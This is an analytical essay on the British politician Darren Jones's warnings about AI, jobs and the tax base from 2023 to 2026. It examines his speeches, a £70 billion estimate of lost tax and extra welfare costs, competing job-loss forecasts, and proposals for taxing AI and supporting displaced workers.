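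The committee's March report, excerpted in Post & Parcel's *Royal Mail has systemically failed to deliver*, covered the use of PDA data and the company's duty to deliver letters six days a week. The committee found that Thompson had misled it at the first hearing, "whether intentionally or inadvertently" (quoted in ChannelX). It also referred the tracking to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

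The case shows why consultation may not be enough. Royal Mail had negotiated with its union and had a written agreement on how managers could use the data, but some managers broke the agreement, by the company's own account. This strengthens the argument for the enforceable code that Jones's committee recommended a month later. The Commons culture committee went further and called for workers' consent as well as consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*.

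### The speech of 29 June 2023

Ten weeks after his committee reported on a shortage of workers, Jones told MPs that there might one day be too few jobs. The shortage was immediate and his warning was about the future, so the two are compatible. In the speech, which Parallel Parliament reprints from Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2023), he said he was raising questions to which he did not have "fully formed answers", but the questions form an argument.

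He began by saying that AI would take over routine tasks for many workers and leave them more interesting ones. But if it raised productivity enough, the country might need fewer workers. It could respond by sharing out the work, with a working week of four days or less. If this were left to the market, the gains would more likely go to large, mostly American technology companies, while workers lost hours or their jobs. He expected new jobs to appear, as they had in earlier industrial revolutions, but doubted that workers had the power or the training to benefit from them. He therefore argued that the state had to act before the change happened.

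The shorter week would be harder to achieve than he suggested. To produce as much in four days as in five, a worker has to produce 25% more per day, which is all of the gain Deloitte forecast for 2035. Jones wanted workers to get "better pay and fewer days at work", but on Deloitte's figure, a universal four-day week at the same weekly pay would leave nothing for a pay rise unless it came out of profits.

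His point about benefits was stronger. Jones said that low-paid workers "might just be able to get by" on universal credit, the UK's main means-tested benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. But he said AI would also affect journalists, lawyers and public sector managers, and universal credit would go "nowhere near covering" their mortgages or rents. In 2023 the basic amount for a single person aged 25 or over was about £369 a month. Tenants could get help with rent up to a local limit, while homeowners could only get a loan towards mortgage interest. A lawyer who lost a well-paid job would have been in financial trouble within months, even if the long-run prospects for employment were good.

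He said most people had no idea where to go for training and could not give up work to take a degree. He wanted workers to be entitled to free, relevant courses at work. This went beyond his committee's report, in which members welcomed the Conservatives' plan for lifelong student loans and asked for a review after its first year.

Jones argued for acting early on AI by comparing it with climate change. People knew the causes of climate change in the 1970s, he said, but let companies take the profits and leave the damage to the public. The comparison holds for the harm done by delay, but less well for how much was known, because in 2023 nobody knew how many jobs AI would remove, or which ones. A government that acted early could have retrained people for work that AI then took over. Better support for people between jobs would be a safer choice, because it is useful whatever the cause of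 unemployment.

In the speech, Jones was a "techno-optimist" about what the state could achieve with AI. He said that AI worried him less than climate change did when he thought about his children's future, and he believed that a country with better work and better public services was within reach. But he thought the bad outcomes were likely without government action, and he had little confidence in what the market would do on its own.

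### Whether it fits his call for AI law

After his passage on training, Jones said that the government's role in this debate was "not about legislation and regulation" but about services, the welfare state and the social contract. Five weeks earlier he had asked for new AI legislation. By "this debate" he probably meant the economic transition. If so, he wanted legislation for problems such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, and better welfare support for people who lose their jobs, such as redundant journalists.

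This works for benefits but not for everything else in the speech. Minutes earlier he had complained of technology "being put upon workers, not developed with them", and of people's fear of being "fired by an algorithm". He said this had to change, but a training service would not change it. In April his own committee had asked for consultation rights and an enforceable code. Some of his other proposals would probably need legislation too. Employers will not honour an entitlement to training at work unless it has a legal basis. He also wanted workers who find new uses for AI at work to be able to protect their ideas and start businesses with them, but British law generally gives employers the rights to what their staff create as part of the job.

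Later in the same debate, Dawn Butler, another Labour MP, called for legally binding rules and a "digital Bill of Rights". Jones did not call for such measures on work that day.

### Between the unions and the market

Jones made a case for consulting workers that was meant to appeal to employers, saying it was in managers' and owners' interests for staff to want to use new technology. He had told Thompson much the same in January, so this was probably his settled view. He is often right, and listening to staff would have saved money in a case Turner described to the committee. Utility engineers had a new driving system that issued perverse instructions. Their employer threatened to discipline them for ignoring it, and when they followed it to the letter they seriously damaged a vehicle.

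Unions want enforceable rights for cases where employers' and workers' interests differ. An employer may gain from a faster pace of work even if its staff hate it, at least until they leave. Turner said that machines had taken over some of the heavy lifting in Amazon's warehouses, but that GMB's members also reported higher, algorithm-led productivity targets. He supported a statutory right to consultation, with a threshold so that it would not apply to every software update, but said it would probably be insufficient unless unions also had access to workplaces. Kind pointed to Germany, where works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) can have a technical expert advise them on AI. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), its evidence to Jones's old committee, describes AI as changing pay and working conditions in virtually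 every sector. Jones endorsed part of the unions' programme while on the committee, but in June he made their complaint without calling for enforceable rights.

Others put more trust in the market. When the Conservative government announced its 2023 white paper, it said that AI would create "new, good quality jobs", and Palmer told the committee that automation was not a "zero-sum game". On this view, cheaper production lowers prices or raises incomes, people spend the difference, and supplying what they buy creates work. Jones accepted that this had happened before. Three years later, the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey gave the optimists some support when he told the Business and Trade Committee that AI had not yet had much effect on labour markets.

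But Jones's question was about who gets the jobs, which a forecast of total jobs does not settle. A 50-year-old retail manager cannot necessarily take a new job in data engineering, especially in another city. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work told the committee that she saw no trend towards good jobs across the country. The market view would be more seriously wrong if AI could also do most of the new jobs, a possibility Jones came close to raising when he spoke of needing fewer workers.

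He did not say who would pay for any of this. He asked whether big technology companies would cover universal credit for the workers they displaced, and answered "Of course not". Companies would not volunteer the money, but Parliament could tax them. Britain already had a 2% tax on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, and he did not say whether he would raise it or extend it to AI. One possible source of money for training was the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that Ross wanted to open up to short courses. Besides the fees, employers would have to release staff for training, which the Confederation of British Industry had told the committee was hard for firms short of workers.

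Better benefits for middle earners would be the most expensive item, and the bill would be highest when fewer people were in work and paying tax. Jones warned that the state might have to "pick up the pieces" without enough money. He did not say how much support a redundant middle earner should get, or for how long.

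## AI in government, jobs and tax revenue, 2024 to 2026

As Chief Secretary to the Treasury, Jones dealt with AI partly as something for the state to buy. He negotiated the June 2025 Spending Review with departments. In that review, the Treasury set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan and told departments to cut their administration costs by around 15% by the end of the decade. In March 2025, the Treasury had also announced a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund for public services. The first grants included £42 million for AI pilot projects and £150 million to pay civil servants who agreed to leave.

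The government was paying for AI and for a smaller civil service at the same time. This does not prove that Jones expected software to do the work of departing staff, and under collective responsibility these were decisions of the government as a whole.

### The warning at the CBI dinner

On 4 June 2026, less than seven weeks before he lost his job, Jones spoke at the annual dinner of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' group. The longest extracts from the speech are in Guido Fawkes (2026), a right-wing political blog that was mocking him. Jones called himself the "Chief Operating Officer in government". He said that AI could now do most of the work he had done as a trainee solicitor, and do it better, but that his firm had hired him for what he might become. If firms stop taking trainees, the country will later be short of experienced people.

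He then said that if wealth came "through technology more than it comes through workers", too few people would be paying tax to fund out-of-work benefits. He said this was not yet a problem but could become one in the next decade.

Both reports of the speech made it sound more dramatic than it was. Guido Fawkes wrote that Jones had blamed youth unemployment on AI, but in the passage it quoted, he called his evidence anecdotal and spoke of what would happen "if those jobs don't exist". Fanatical Futurist's *AI could collapse the British welfare state warns UK government Minister* (2026) quotes him on benefits becoming unaffordable, but not on the welfare state collapsing.

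In June 2023 Jones had worried mainly that universal credit was too low for people like lawyers who had been made redundant, but he was now asking whether the state could still afford out-of-work benefits at all.

Other ministers had been more guarded. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that in autumn 2025 the employment minister, Diana Johnson, told an MP that her department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment. But a Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, none of them for publication. Kanishka Narayan said only that the government was "planning for varied outcomes", according to City AM's *Whitehall pledges skills drive as AI wounds UK's job market*. Jones went further than either of them and kept making the argument after he left, so the view is very probably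 his own.

### The lecture's chain from work to public services

On 21 September the International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reported a stronger version of the warning, with a "populist backlash" in the headline. The warning was still conditional on automation removing jobs faster than new ones appeared, in which case tax receipts would fall and welfare costs would rise.

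Ten weeks later he gave the reasoning in his Mackintosh lecture. Jones said that for almost 70 years Labour had relied on a bargain in which the economy grows, the state taxes the proceeds fairly and the money pays for public services. The bargain depends on people earning wages, spending them and paying tax on them. He saw two ways AI could break it. Productivity could rise while employment fell because AI agents were doing the work, or Britain could generate wealth and send it to the United States in payment for American technology.

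UK tax revenue depends heavily on wages. Employment taxes brought in £528 billion in 2025/26, according to the accountancy magazine AB. This was nearly half of all UK tax. Employees paid £380 billion of it in income tax and national insurance, and employers paid the rest. The US government is more exposed, since taxes on labour supply two-thirds of federal revenue, as Wenger (2026) points out in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* Britain also has VAT, which it collects on what people buy, regardless of who or what made it.

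But when a firm replaces an employee, the money it saves does not vanish, and the state can tax some of it. Take someone on £35,000. With national insurance the employer pays £39,500, of which about £10,800 goes to the state. Suppose the firm replaces this person with software that costs £5,000 a year and keeps the other £34,500 as profit. Corporation tax at 25% recovers about £8,600, so the state loses about £2,200, plus any benefits. If the software costs £20,000 and the seller pays its taxes in America, corporation tax recovers only about £4,900 and the loss is about £5,900. (If the firm cuts its prices instead, customers get the gain and the sums are harder to do.)

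Jones's two risks make each other worse. A lost job costs the Treasury much more when most of the money saved on wages goes abroad. It may cost nothing if the worker soon finds similar work, because the state then taxes both the new wage and the extra profit.

The tax system may also encourage firms to replace workers with AI. Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* compares an average tax of 31.4% on employing someone in 2025 with 20% VAT on an AI agent. For most firms the gap is larger, because a VAT-registered business can usually reclaim the VAT on what it buys, though banks and insurers often cannot. An MP complained of "a direct tax incentive to automate a worker out of a job" in a Commons debate that Westminster Brief reprints.

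Jones said that Britain risked becoming "a sophisticated customer" of American suppliers. He added that he was not against American technology and that sovereignty did not mean nationalisation. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, gives a different reason for a country to have its own AI, as insurance against disruption to its supply. This insurance would have value even if American companies paid all their tax in Britain.

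### The £70 billion estimate

Jones took his figures from the Windfall Trust, a policy organisation founded in 2025. *Navigating the social and economic implications of AI* (Ghelani, 2026) describes the trust's work on the extreme case in which AI takes over a wide range of human tasks and creates enormous wealth, with scenarios set in 2030. Ghelani, who runs a benefits software company, attended one of the trust's events, where engineers from the AI companies thought the 2030 scenario too cautious.

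Jones said the Trust had estimated that falling employment could affect between one and seven million UK workers, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. It could cost up to £50 billion in lost tax from workers and up to £20 billion in extra welfare spending. He compared the total of £70 billion with the defence budget without saying that it was a maximum.

He did not say whether "affected" workers would all be unemployed or some would have lower pay or shorter hours. He also gave no time period and did not say whether the Trust had allowed for tax on new jobs and higher profits.

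Spread over seven million workers, £70 billion is £10,000 each, about £7,100 in lost tax and £2,900 in benefits. The upper figure of £70 billion almost certainly corresponds to the upper figure of seven million workers, since spread over one million it would be £70,000 each, far more than most people earn. At £10,000 each, one million affected workers would cost £10 billion, which is still a large sum but a seventh of the one Jones gave his audience.

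The interpretation of the tax figure depends on whether it includes employer's national insurance. If it doesn't, the figure is consistent with seven million typical full-time workers losing a whole year's pay, because someone on about £38,000, close to the full-time median, pays roughly £7,100 a year in income tax and employee national insurance. The Treasury would also lose nearly £5,000 in employer's national insurance at that salary. If the estimate includes this, £7,100 matches a salary of only about £26,500, which is low for the office work most exposed to AI. In that case the Trust probably assumed that many of the seven million would keep some work or find more.

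The benefits figure supports the same conclusion. Basic universal credit for a single adult aged 25 or over is now about £425 a month, or £5,100 a year, before any help with rent or children. An average of £2,900 implies that many of the seven million would not claim for the full year. Some would be back at work, and others would have a working partner or more than £16,000 in savings, which rules out a claim. Ghelani wants to raise or remove the savings limit to protect middle earners, which would address part of Jones's 2023 complaint and add to the £20 billion.

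### How other forecasts compare

Two older forecasts, both from 2024, give context for the seven million. IPPR, the think tank whose journal published Jones's lecture, models in *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* both the AI available in early 2024 and a later stage at which firms have built AI into their systems. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* covers several decades, and Vickers's article details its scenarios.

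| Forecast | Workers or jobs | Timing | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust, quoted by Jones | 1 to 7 million workers affected | Depends on the pace of adoption | Not stated in the lecture |
| Tony Blair Institute, most likely case | Nearly 1.5 million jobs lost | Redundancies peak near 100,000 a year around 2040 | New tasks make up for the losses after about 5 years |
| Tony Blair Institute, most damaging case | 3 million jobs lost | Redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s | The same, after about 10 years |
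| IPPR, 2024 AI, central case | 545,000 jobs lost | Not dated | GDP higher by £64 billion a year |
| IPPR, 2024 AI, worst case | 1.5 million jobs lost | Not dated | None |

The Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could save British firms almost a quarter of their staff's time, equal to the yearly output of six million workers. In its worst case, half that many people would lose their jobs. A figure of close to seven million "affected" might therefore measure the work AI could do rather than the number of people it would put out of work.

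Growth matters just as much. At Jones's figure of £10,000 per lost job, the 545,000 job losses in IPPR's central case would cost the state about £5.5 billion a year. But Britain collects more than a third of its GDP in tax, so the extra £64 billion of output would bring in over £20 billion at the average rate, and the Treasury would still gain overall at half that rate. In the worst case, the state loses £15 billion and gets nothing back. AI would do what Jones fears only if it replaced people without adding much to output, or if the Treasury could not tax the gains. His lecture assumes that productivity rises, so his case depends heavily on the gains escaping tax.

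Both forecasts may underestimate how quickly AI will displace workers. IPPR's Carsten Jung told Vickers that AI agents were in their infancy when he and his colleagues wrote their forecast, and that the later stage now looked closer. A peak in redundancies around 2040 seems late, given that AI systems could already complete long pieces of office work on their own by 2026. A faster transition does more harm even if the final number of jobs is the same, because more people are looking for work at once.

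### British jobs in 2026

Unemployment was rising when Jones spoke to the CBI. According to Fanatical Futurist, the OECD expected the UK rate to rise from 4.8% in 2025 to 5.5% in 2026, the largest increase in the G7. The CBI soon forecast that 200,000 more people would be out of work that year, as City AM's *CBI* (2026) reported.

AI is only one possible cause of job losses. At the dinner where Jones gave his warning, the CBI's chief executive, Rain Newton-Smith, blamed a record business tax burden for putting jobs at risk, according to CBI (2026). Employers have an interest in blaming tax, but their explanation also covers industries that AI had barely touched, such as hospitality. City AM reported that hospitality lost 69,000 jobs between April and autumn 2025, after employers' national insurance went up.

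Comparing firms gives better evidence of an AI effect. Vickers describes a King's College London study of millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%, and became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise a vacancy. The drop was sharpest for technical jobs such as software engineering, while adverts for sales representatives rose slightly. National insurance alone does not easily explain this pattern. However, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so some of the fall might have happened without AI. The results are also consistent with Carl-Benedikt Frey's evidence to MPs that AI had not yet had much effect overall, since exposed firms can shrink while others grow.

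These findings support what Jones said about trainees in June better than his November lecture, in which he warned that some businesses were considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience to make way for younger, cheaper staff who use AI better. Both could happen at different firms, but so far the British data show young people losing out.

The government's planning gives his forecast only limited support. In the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), officials conceded that the evidence did not "yet provide clear answers" to many of the most important policy questions. Four days after the CBI dinner, the Treasury and the technology department published *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the prospectus for a joint research body. It describes a wide range of plausible outcomes and reports little evidence so far of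 higher productivity in firms or the economy. One of five official scenarios for 2030 combines widespread job losses with rapid AI progress and strong growth, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. In another, AI progresses more slowly than expected. The scenarios are for testing policies and are not forecasts.

The data can neither confirm nor rule out Jones's warning. But waiting for better data is risky. An IPPR author argued on PoliticsHome that no government will make major spending changes before large effects appear, and that by then it will be too late. That is a good reason to prepare measures that ministers can introduce quickly, but a weaker reason to spend tens of billions now.

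### What "pro-worker" would require

Jones said government should shape the change AI brings and make it "pro-worker, not anti-worker". He argued that other countries would overtake Britain if it "turned AI off", and that leaving AI to the market would risk a modern version of deindustrialisation and the social damage that followed.

Hardly anyone in British politics would disagree. On the day of the lecture, Liz Kendall, Starmer's last technology secretary, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that the choice was between shaping AI and "being left at its mercy". Ministers also use the verb "shape" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*. Kendall admitted that AI had not been a top priority for government so far, a period that includes the two years when she and Jones were both ministers.

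Economists define pro-worker AI more strictly, as AI that raises the value of human work. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson concluded in 2026 that only technology that creates new tasks for people does this unambiguously. A tool that makes existing staff faster may raise their pay or let the employer manage with fewer of them, depending on how much more the firm can sell. A tool that lets beginners work like experts helps the beginners but harms experts whose skill was scarce. Jones described this case when he spoke of experienced staff making way for younger ones with AI.

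Even new tasks may not help the people who lose the old ones. A witness told the Business and Trade Committee that technology had turned bankers into relationship managers, which did not necessarily help the original bank tellers. Firms may hire people who already have the new skills instead of retraining their staff. A government that took the definition seriously would therefore have to pay for retraining as well as influence what developers build, perhaps through research grants and its own purchasing. Jones made a start on this in June, when he asked technology companies how young people would learn if AI did the simple work.

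The AI passage of the published lecture contains no tax, benefit or training scheme. Others have been more specific about money:

- McElroy (2026), in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*, reported a think tank's case for taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Britain could in principle charge this on use in Britain, wherever the supplier is based, but it would hit helpful tools as hard as those that replace people.
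- Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP, wanted firms to pay the equivalent of national insurance for each AI agent doing work that people used to do. A Treasury minister replied that robots are not employees. A greater difficulty is counting agents, when one program can do a tenth of the work of fifty people.
- Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it, in Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*.

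Such ideas have had little public attention. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) recalls writing a paper on tax for IPPR that summer. Newspapers attacked the paper's small proposal about working pensioners and ignored its discussion of how to fund public services if AI erodes the tax base.

Jones's answer was that Britain must become "a creator of AI value, not merely a consumer of it". This would make more of the profit taxable in Britain instead of going to America, but it would not by itself help employment. Jones asked whether the gains from AI would reach an administrator in a finance department. If a British company rather than an American one automated that job, the Treasury would get more of the money, but the administrator would still be out of work.
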